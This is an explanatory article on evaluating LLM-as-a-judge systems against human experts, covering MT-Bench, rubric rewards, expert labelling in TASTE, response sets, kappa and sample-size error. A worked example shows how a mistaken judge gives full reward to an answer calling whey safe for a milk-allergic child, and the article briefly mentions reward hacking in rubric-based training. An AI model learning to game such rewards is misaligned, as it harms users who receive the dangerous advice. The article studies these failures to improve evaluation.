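# Benchmarks for LLM-as-a-Judge, and When Judge Models Disagree with Human Experts

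## What a judge model does and why its verdicts need checking

A judge model is a language model used to assess output, usually another model's. It reads a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict, such as which answer is better, a score out of ten, or a pass or fail. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It caught on because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures don't work when good answers can differ in wording, since they count the words an answer shares with a sample written in advance.

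The most visible use of judge models is scoring benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index of model ability that combines nine benchmarks. Based on its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judge models do some or all of the grading in at least four of the nine, and those four account for 45% of the index's weight.

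Judge models also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. A program can compute the reward for arithmetic or code but not for medical advice, so developers use a judge model there, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did for medicine and science. A bad verdict can therefore distort the model's training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the judge changed the trained model, even with the same grading criteria.

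A judge can also screen answers, reading each one before the user does and holding it back if it fails. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) included five models that developers had tuned to work as both judge and filter. Each screening error affects an individual user, whereas errors in a benchmark may average out over thousands of questions.

### The forms a verdict takes

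Suppose a parent writes that their six-year-old has a milk allergy and asks whether a snack bar containing whey is all right. Answer A is four neat paragraphs that explain how to read a label, warn against casein, suggest an oat bar instead, and state that whey is safe because cheesemakers have separated it from the curds. Answer B is two sentences: "No. Whey is a milk protein, so don't give it to him." B is correct, and following A's advice could put the child in hospital.

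In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and names a winner or a tie. Here it should name B. This method works well when answers are close in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer alone avoids this problem, but according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), single scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. A scale without further instructions also leaves the judge to decide how far one dangerous sentence cancels three useful paragraphs, so A might deserve a 2 or a 6 out of ten. Pass/fail grading removes this question of degree, and A fails.

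Medical studies of judge models mostly use single-answer grading. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, of which 42 graded answers one at a time and seven compared pairs.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for one question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations; physicians wrote the rubrics, and 262 of them helped build the test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

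To turn a rubric into a training reward, developers give each criterion a weight, positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it should not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which ignores the minus signs on the negative weights. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria that hold and the undesirable ones that do not, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so it lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the allergy question, applied by one judge that gets the facts right and another that treats whey as safe.

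| Criterion | Weight | A, sound judge | B, sound judge | A, mistaken judge | B, mistaken judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice about whey | +5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Names other milk ingredients to avoid | +2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Suggests a milk-free alternative | +1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recommends food that could cause a reaction | −5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Reward | | 3/13 = 0.23 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 13/13 = 1.00 | 5/13 = 0.38 |

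A single factual error by the judge reverses the ranking and gives the dangerous answer full marks. Training on those rewards would produce more answers like A. The rubric is partly at fault, because "Gives correct advice about whey" doesn't state the correct advice, so the judge has to supply it. If a dietitian had written "says that whey is a milk protein and that the child must avoid it", the judge would only have to check whether the answer says this.

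Showing the judge a trusted reference answer next to the one it is grading helps in much the same way. Zheng's team tested this on ten maths questions, each with the two answers in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to six, and showing it a reference cut it to three. The reference helped even though it was only GPT-4's own earlier solution, not an independently trusted answer. In one case GPT-4 correctly added up a bookshop bill when asked separately ($280), but endorsed $295 when judging an answer that gave that figure.

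The last form is the critique, a written account of what is wrong or right with an answer. A model asked to write one is called a critic. A useful critique of A would be: "The answer calls whey safe. Whey is a milk protein and this child could react to it." The other forms can hide a bad reason behind a correct verdict. For example, a judge could correctly pick B because it is shorter, without detecting the error about whey.

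### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Much of the early confidence in judge models comes from Zheng's paper. Other groups were also trying judge models in early 2023, but this was the first systematic study. Its abstract reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, the same level of agreement as between humans. Because that claim has been repeated so often, this section examines what it covers.

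MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students. The paper calls them experts on the grounds that they were more skilled than average crowd workers. They received questions at random rather than by field, could skip up to five, and could look at a solution for some maths and reasoning questions. They cast about 3,000 votes.

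GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time, because judge models tend to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. If the two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
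|---|---|---|---|
| First question, all votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, all votes | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The famous figure excludes ties. On the first question, that leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons and removes more than a third, the ones where GPT-4 or the person saw no clear winner. Results were similar on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote. GPT-4 matched those voters 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

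The average also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for those of very different quality. A comparison between this month's version of a model and last month's falls near the 70% end.

Comparing GPT-4's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other slightly favors GPT-4, for a reason given in the paper's appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The appendix gives as a ceiling the rate at which single raters agree with the majority, which was 90% on the first question. The human baseline also rests on few votes per item. *Rating Roulette* (2025) counted 761 items with more than one human vote, 599 of which had exactly two. Another re-analysis, *STABLEVAL* (2026), calculated agreement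 over individual responses instead of pairs and got an average of 53%, with annotators unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. The two calculations are not comparable, but neither suggests that the raters were a reliable standard.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, they saw its explanation. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper takes this as a sign that the judge can help people judge better. It may also mean that raters were unsure of many of these votes.

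None of this makes it a bad study, since it was open about its limits and released its data. But the use of judge models spread much faster than the practice of checking them. In June 2023 LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added scores graded by GPT-4 to its public leaderboard (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). By 2024 a benchmark had GPT-4 compare each model with a fixed baseline on 500 hard Arena prompts, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used it to test other judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on language generation. Fewer than 1% used judge models before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) reported comparing it with people.

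Language models did that counting too, but Yang and colleagues checked them against human readers on 110 papers, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge model. They also found that papers with a judge model were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation, so judge models have not simply replaced it. But of the 433 papers that had ratings from both judge models and people, 179 reported no comparison between them.

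### A fact, a preference or an expert's judgement

An agreement figure means little until one knows what the judge was supposed to agree with. The easiest standard is a checkable fact, such as whether whey is a milk protein, because the answer does not depend on who is grading. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, the judge checks whether each response matches a known answer. People re-graded 450 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 22 answers that they rejected and rejected nine that they accepted. This 93% agreement is a good result for a task where someone had already worked out the right answer.

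The evidence is encouraging even for judgements made without an answer key. Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy wherever the true answers are available. But a ranking pools many verdicts, so scattered mistakes can cancel out. The parent with the snack bar gets only one answer, and the agreement between rankings doesn't show that this answer is right.

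MT-Bench instead measured the preferences of lay people, meaning people without a qualification in the question's field. That seems the right standard for a blog post about Hawaii, where the aim is to please readers, but it is the wrong one for the allergy question. A parent who does not know what whey is cannot see the error in A and has good reason to prefer the fuller answer. A judge that predicted such votes perfectly would score 100% agreement and recommend A. The MT-Bench prompt also leans toward A. Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and A can beat B on depth and detail even though B is more accurate.

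Specialised work needs the judgement of experts, people qualified in the field the answer belongs to. Besides checking facts, an allergist would ask whether B is so short that the parent will miss casein on the next label, and whether either answer should have covered what to do if the child reacts. Experts can differ on such points, so the fair baseline for a judge is how often two experts agree with each other, rather than 100%. The gap between lay and expert standards can be wide. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same GPT-4 judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% and with psychologists 60%. GPT-4 is long obsolete and newer judges may agree with experts more often, but the 80% figure isn't evidence of that, because it measures agreement with people who weren't recruited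 as experts in what they graded.

Testing an evaluator is called meta-evaluation. For a judge model, this means collecting items that have a trusted verdict, called the label, running the judge on them, and comparing its verdicts with the labels. HealthBench includes a meta-evaluation task, which UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a public implementation, lists separately from the main test. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which the judge permanently replaces the human evaluators once agreement passes a chosen threshold.

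Checking a judge model against human labels is only as sound as the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement with human ratings proves little if nobody has established what the ratings measure. Its example is SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies asked judge models to score fluency from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, often one summary at a time, and one study gave no definition of fluency. The judges' scores may correlate with the human ratings, but it is hard to tell what the correlation means. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys, with some optimism, the use of another model to check the judge. This doesn't help much, because someone still has to test the second model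 against labels.

Anyone deciding whether a judge model can stand in for experts first needs to have qualified people label a sample and to measure how far they agree with each other. The next step is to compare the judge's verdicts with those labels, using measures that allow for chance agreement (usually Cohen's kappa) and that count bad answers accepted separately from good answers rejected. Published benchmarks of verdicts and critiques show how the judge performs on material that others have labelled, and studies from the relevant field, such as medicine, law or mathematics, show where judges have failed there before. Each remaining disagreement needs to be traced to its cause, because the remedy depends on whether the problem lies in the judge (for instance, a bias towards its own output), the rubric or the labels.

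## Obtaining expert labels good enough to test a judge

Anyone collecting expert labels has to decide who counts as an expert, how many experts rate each item, whether they compare answers or score them, whether they talk to each other, and how to handle items they disagree on. These choices set the standard a judge model has to meet, and a careless one can make the model look better or worse than it is.

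*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) documents all five choices unusually well. It asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, then tested whether language models preferred the same ones. Research proposals are a hard case because they have no answer key, and even running a project may not show whether it was the best use of the time.

### Who rates, and how many

An expert in a field is not always qualified to judge work in all its subfields. A dietitian who works with athletes is a doubtful choice for the child with the milk allergy. The ten TASTE researchers came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, and had as little as six months of experience and at most four years. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that some of them rated proposals outside their own area. Raters could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge, and they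 reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues recommend matching raters to narrower specialisms in future projects.

With one rater per item, a good label can't be told from an odd one. A second rater can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it, which was a problem for much of MT-Bench. TASTE assigned four researchers to each of 45 research questions, and each question came with three proposals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the stated pace, that is about 90 hours of expert time for a final benchmark of 92 pairs.

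### Scores, comparisons and discussion

Asking experts to compare proposals directly avoids arguments about what a score of 3 means. Scoring yields more comparisons, because someone who has scored thirty proposals has implicitly compared every pair of them. TASTE collected both scores and rankings. On the rating form, researchers scored each of three proposals from 1 to 5 on its problem and research question, on its approach, and overall. They also ranked the proposals, with ties allowed, wrote comments, and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question.

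The instructions tied the overall scale to familiar examples. A 1 was a typical language-model idea, a 3 was something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 was worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The instructions also told researchers to judge the ideas themselves rather than how well each one answered the question, which matters for the model results below.

The benchmark uses only the overall scores. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, so nobody compared them side by side. The label comes from subtracting one score from the other.

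Each researcher first spent 90 minutes alone rating the proposals for five questions. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements for an hour, and each person revised their own ratings. Baig and colleagues recorded these conversations and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can resolve these three kinds of disagreement, which make up about a third of the total. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

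Two researchers discussed a simple project to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces. One favoured the project, but the other thought it lacked novelty. They still disagreed after the discussion, and there's no reason to think either had made a mistake.

If two people agree after an hour of discussion, one may simply have persuaded the other. TASTE therefore split the four researchers into two pairs and compared each person's preferences with those of the pair they had not spoken to. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs agreed on proposals answering the same question.

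| Confidence of the person giving the label | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Ten people with relevant experience, rating alone, agreed barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which went from 53% to 49% across all confidence levels. The improvement to 68% appears only among labels that people still felt strongly about after talking. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave just 57%, so pooling two opinions doesn't by itself explain the gain. Discussion plausibly made "strong" ratings more reliable because people who had misread something found out. However, the 68% figure is based on only about 60 comparisons.

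### What to do with disputed items

The case for discarding disputed items is that effectively random labels are useless for training or testing a judge. Suppose a share *d* of the labels are coin tosses and a judge gets a fraction *a* of the others right. Its expected score is (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*/2. If 40% of labels are coin tosses, a judge that is right on 90% of the sound labels scores 74%, and one that is right on 70% of them scores 62%. The 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 12 points, which could easily disappear in a small test set.

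The argument against dropping items on which experts disagree is that the judge will still face such hard items in use. A judge might score 95% on nutrition questions where every dietitian agrees, then give equally confident verdicts on questions where dietitians hesitate, so its test score would overstate how reliable it is.

Discarding pairs can also make a judge look worse, relative to experts, than it would in use. In TASTE, a judge that matches the labels 60% of the time compares badly with researchers at 77%. On the unfiltered pairs, where researchers agree about half the time, the same judge would look as good as another researcher. Random guessing would too, which is a fair argument for filtering in this case.

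TASTE kept a pair of proposals only if the labeler had strong confidence in both ratings after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Of the 285 comparisons between proposals on the same question that remained after discussion, 58 met the confidence requirement, and 18 of those also had the two-point gap. Requiring the gap raised agreement by another 15 percentage points, whether the proposals addressed the same question or different ones.

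These filters rightly use one person's confidence and scores, not whether others agreed. Removing every pair where the outside researchers objected would have made human agreement 100% by construction. But Baig and colleagues checked the filters on the same researchers whose agreement they then report, so the final figure may be somewhat too high.

Marking disputed items and reporting the judge's results on them separately is a better default than discarding them. TASTE allows something like this, because a few disputes survived its filters. Outside researchers mostly agreed with the label on 63 of the 92 pairs, mostly disagreed on 16, were evenly split on six, and gave no clear preference on seven. The best model matched 64% of the labels these researchers supported and 56% of those they opposed. Because it did only a little better on the supported labels, bad labels can't be the main reason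 for its low score.

### Why human agreement is 77% or 83%

The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which cut the set to 92 pairs, and estimated human agreement at 77%. The 53% and 68% figures cover only proposals on the same question, while the 77% figure covers mostly proposals on different questions and needs a different counting method, so the three figures should not be read as steady improvement on one measure.

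The reason is that often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The estimate therefore compares one score for each proposal, drawn from the researchers outside the labeller's discussion pair, and the two scores may come from different people. Suppose a strict researcher gives the stronger proposal a 3 and a generous one gives the weaker proposal a 4. This counts as disagreement with the label, even if neither researcher prefers the weaker proposal.

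Counting only pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals avoids this problem and gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could do this for only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% figure covers 85 pairs because the other seven were ties. The authors think 77% is slightly too low, and they are probably right, but the 50 pairs may also be easier, so differences in how people use the scale may not explain the whole gap.

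The human agreement figure is also less certain than it looks. It ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped under the cap. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the set mostly tests a judge against the taste of two people, even if others often share it. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals reduces the set to 52 pairs, on which human agreement is about 70% and the best model scores 62%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to eight.

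### How the models did

In the main version of the test, nineteen models each saw two proposals and the researchers' instructions, and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so only Fable 5 beat guessing, and it did so by a narrow margin that one of nineteen models might reach by chance.

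The set-up affected scores nearly as much as the choice of model. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' instructions, and 48% with them but at its lowest reasoning effort. Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own preference instead of a prediction. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 66% when also shown examples of earlier ratings. These differences are within or close to the noise, but anyone testing a judge should at least give it the instructions the experts had.

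Baig and colleagues are optimistic that future models could close the gap, and point out that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 of the 92 pairs that were drawn from different questions. On the other 18, where each pair shares a question, it scored 31%. Both scores come from the version of the test that displays the research questions. With the questions hidden, Fable 5 scored 61% on the 74 pairs and 47% on the 18. Outside researchers agreed with 76% of the labels on the 74 pairs and 82% on the 18.

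The paper's explanation is that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question, despite instructions to ignore this. A classifier labeled 42% of the models' justifications as based on the question when both proposals shared a question, and 5% when they did not. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs. This fits the explanation, but it amounts to only about three pairs per model. The explanation also accounts better for why models score below chance on these pairs than for why hiding the question raises them only to about chance.

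Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' judgments of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' labels (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences. Those preferences followed their judgments of importance, which predicted the labels poorly. This suggests that the models could often recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight when choosing between proposals.

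Newer models were not reliably better at the test. Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while its Haiku 4.5, released nine months earlier, scored 56%. This difference is well within the margin of error.

### Did anyone have enough time?

One objection to TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models got a fair chance, so the benchmark compares their hurried first impressions. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including solo reading and discussion. The models answered without web search, so they could not look up relevant papers when judging novelty.

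The objection has some force. Baig and colleagues report a side experiment on longer proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings, in which researchers agreed only about half the time. They concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion stage. In the main study, more reasoning helped Fable 5 but not most other models, so extra time alone probably wouldn't help those models. These results don't show how a day with the literature would affect either the reviewers or the models.

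A related complaint is that the researchers talked to each other and the models did not. One author replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking than from a staged conversation, but agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. The data support that narrower claim, since a lone researcher giving a first impression would not reach 77% either.

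### When more than one verdict is defensible

The two researchers who disagreed about the jailbreak project had both understood it, but requiring a single label in such a case treats one of them as wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for a "response set" of every verdict they consider reasonable.

In an invented example, 100 dietitians judge whether the two-sentence answer about whey gives the parent enough information. Forty would say only yes, 20 would say only no, and 40 think either verdict is reasonable. If those last 40 all choose "no" when forced to pick one, the result is 60 to 40 against the answer. If they all choose "yes", it is 80 to 20 in favour. The majority label flips even though the dietitians' opinions are the same. A judge model that matched those opinions exactly would appear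 wrong if its forced choice went the other way.

A 60–40 forced vote could equally come from 60 people who firmly reject the answer and 40 who firmly accept it, and the votes alone can't distinguish the two situations. To tell them apart, Guerdan and colleagues use the probability that someone who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. In the example where the undecided dietitians choose "no", this is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. If all 60 firmly reject the answer, it is zero. In judge models rating the fluency of summaries, the same probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so the models break ties in very different ways.

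With response sets, the label is a pair of numbers. In the example, 80% of dietitians find "yes" reasonable and 60% find "no" reasonable. The two can add up to more than 100% because a dietitian can accept both answers. The judge also gives response sets, over several runs. If it accepts "yes" in 75% of runs and "no" in 50%, the squared differences add up to 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125. Averaging this sum over all items gives the judge's error, and the judge with the lowest error is closest to the experts.

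The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested the idea on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. In uses such as filtering out bad answers or estimating how common they are, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets.

The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often human raters would have accepted a second verdict. They tried a range of values taken from the judge models. The mechanism is convincing, but the 31% is a worst case under those assumptions. The tasks also involved rating qualities such as fluency, relevance and toxicity, not specialised professional work.

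The easiest fix is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, the paper recommends collecting response sets, which takes raters more effort. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In the paper's experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If a team can't do that either, it is better to compare the judge's spread of verdicts with the raters' spread than with the majority label. This advice applies to verdicts with a few fixed options, not to continuous scores.

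Response sets can still contain mistakes. A dietitian who accepts "whey is safe" for this child has made an error, and recording it as a second defensible verdict would lead to wrong conclusions about the judge. Discussion helps because experts can catch misreadings before they say which verdicts they would still defend, but they won't catch an error they all share.

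## Measuring agreement and correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a panel of dietitians labels 200 of an AI assistant's answers to questions about food allergies, accepting 160 and rejecting 40. A judge model then grades the same answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Experts reject | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

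The judge matches the panel on 154 + 10 = 164 answers, or 82%, which is close to the MT-Bench figure. But it passes 30 of the 40 answers that the dietitians would not give to a parent.

### What 82% agreement leaves out

The true positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, is 154/160 = 96.25%. The true negative rate, the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, is 10/40 = 25%. Overall agreement is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of answer is: 0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 25% = 82%. When most answers are acceptable, the true negative rate has little effect on overall agreement, so a judge that accepted every answer would still reach 80%.

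Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. The experts accept 80% of answers and the judge accepts 92%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6% of answers and both would reject 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6%, so they would agree 75.2% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

(0.82 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.27

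For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is 80% and so is actual agreement, which makes kappa 0.

Kappa identifies a lazy judge, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A very strict judge that rejected all 40 bad answers and 83 of the 160 good ones would also have a kappa of 0.27, with only 58.5% agreement. For allergy advice, the lenient judge is dangerous while the strict one is a nuisance, so anyone choosing between them needs separate rates for good and bad answers.

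### What correlation hides

When judges give scores instead of verdicts, papers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that always scores two points higher than the experts has a perfect correlation of 1. If the pass mark is 6 out of 10, that judge passes every answer the experts gave a 4.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) found a similar pattern in real judges. When grading translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), the models mostly used the top of the scale, while people spread their scores out. A simple linear mapping from the judge's labels to the human ones brought the two closer. This correction requires some human scores, and the correlation alone would not show that it is needed.

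Correlation can also make a judge look worse than it is when the human scores barely vary. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges scored whether two database entries referred to the same thing. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 on the true matches. People had scored all the true matches high, so there was almost no ranking for the judges to reproduce.

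*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge-model ratings of the same 300 responses for traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on single responses. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlations substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness. Like agreement between rankings, the averaged figure is a poor guide to agreement on single responses.

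### Agreement between experts as the baseline

Whether a kappa of 0.27 is poor depends on how well a person would do. Say another dietitian grades the 200 answers alone, also accepts 160, and matches the panel on 180. Her agreement is 90% and her kappa is 0.69. The judge's agreement, at 82%, is only eight points lower than hers, but its kappa is less than half of hers. She also catches 30 of the 40 bad answers, while the judge catches ten.

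A comparison between a judge model and a human rater has to measure both in the same way, and published comparisons often don't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed three studies of judges in software engineering. The usual method measures how well the judge agrees with the median of several human ratings, then compares the result with how well individual people agree with each other. The median smooths out each rater's quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's ratings.

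In one of the three studies, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. To measure agreement, He and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters and graded scales. On the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the raters' median. A single rater compared with the median of the other five scored 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's advantage looks larger if the raters are instead compared with each other, which gives 0.40.

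Looking only at disputed items creates a second problem. Choosing items because the raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will show low agreement, but it doesn't put a judge that took no part in the choice at the same disadvantage. He and colleagues tested this on code summaries by treating a human rater as the judge. That person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

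With the baseline matched, the best judge from each original study scored below people overall, though the gap on code readability could be due to chance. Newer models did not close the gap. When judging whether a summary of Java code covered the content, a held-out person scored 0.84, compared with 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alpha, like kappa, can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. On 85 notes where all six people gave identical scores, Opus 4.8's alpha was −0.03, which He and colleagues attribute to the skewed scores.

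*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) comes closer to good practice. For each of three criteria, it reports the judge's kappa alongside the range between pairs of five experts, for example 0.77 for the judge and 0.62 to 0.88 for the experts. The judge's figures use pooled labels, so they have the flaw just described. But the paper also compares the judge with each expert separately and gets 0.66 to 0.88, which is a fairer comparison. For its graded criterion, it uses a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

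### A test for replacing a rater

Even with a fair baseline, someone has to decide how much agreement with human raters is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that decision into a statistical test, which needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for every answer, whether that rater or the judge comes closer to the verdicts of the remaining raters. The judge's "advantage probability" is the share of answers on which it does at least as well as the rater, and the rater's is the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge, so ties count for both. The judge beats the rater if its probability is significantly higher than the rater's probability minus a margin, which stands for the money and effort saved by not hiring the rater. Calderon and colleagues repeat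 this for each rater, adjust for the number of tests, and accept the judge as a replacement if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose Anna is closer on 26 of the 200 answers, the judge is closer on six, and the other 168 are ties. Her probability is 194/200 = 0.97 and the judge's is 174/200 = 0.87. The judge easily beats her with a margin of 0.2, but doesn't beat her with a margin of 0.1. A judge can therefore pass while being measurably worse than the people it replaces. That may be a sensible trade-off, but a team should choose the margin before it sees the results.

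Rare failures are a bigger worry. If three dietitians agree on all 200 answers and reject 20 of them, a judge that accepts everything still matches each dietitian 90% of the time. It trails each by 0.1, so it passes the basic test when the allowed margin is 0.2. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone screening for rare, dangerous answers should use. They also allow a threshold stricter than half when the stakes are high.

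Some of the same researchers have since published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which drops the requirement that the same people label every item. Eleven of their 20 datasets could not meet that requirement. The test draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and compares the alpha of the mixed panel with that of the all-human panel over many random resamples. The judge passes if, allowing for sampling error, it increases disagreement by no more than a set proportion, 10% by default. The judge that accepts everything fails this test, because when the dietitians never disagree, the allowed increase is zero.

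Under the standard prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). Counting each judge's best result from five prompting techniques raised the pass rate to 47%. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it where human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement among the raters for a judge to preserve. The research proposals in TASTE would probably have fallen below that threshold before filtering.

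### Why 92 pairs leave ten points of doubt

A judge's score on a sample differs from its score on all the answers it might meet. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. TASTE's best model matched 60% of 92 labels:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

The interval runs from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 70%, which is fairly good. Halving its width would take four times as many pairs. The interval is also slightly too narrow, because the formula assumes the pairs are independent and many of them share a proposal.

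In the allergy example, the experts rejected only 40 of the 200 answers they labeled. The true negative rate is estimated from those 40 alone, so the estimate of 25% has an interval of about 12% to 38%. If bad answers are rare, it makes sense to find and label more of them. Adding them changes overall agreement and kappa, which depend on the mix of good and bad answers, but it should not bias the estimates of the true positive and true negative rates as long as the added answers are typical bad answers.

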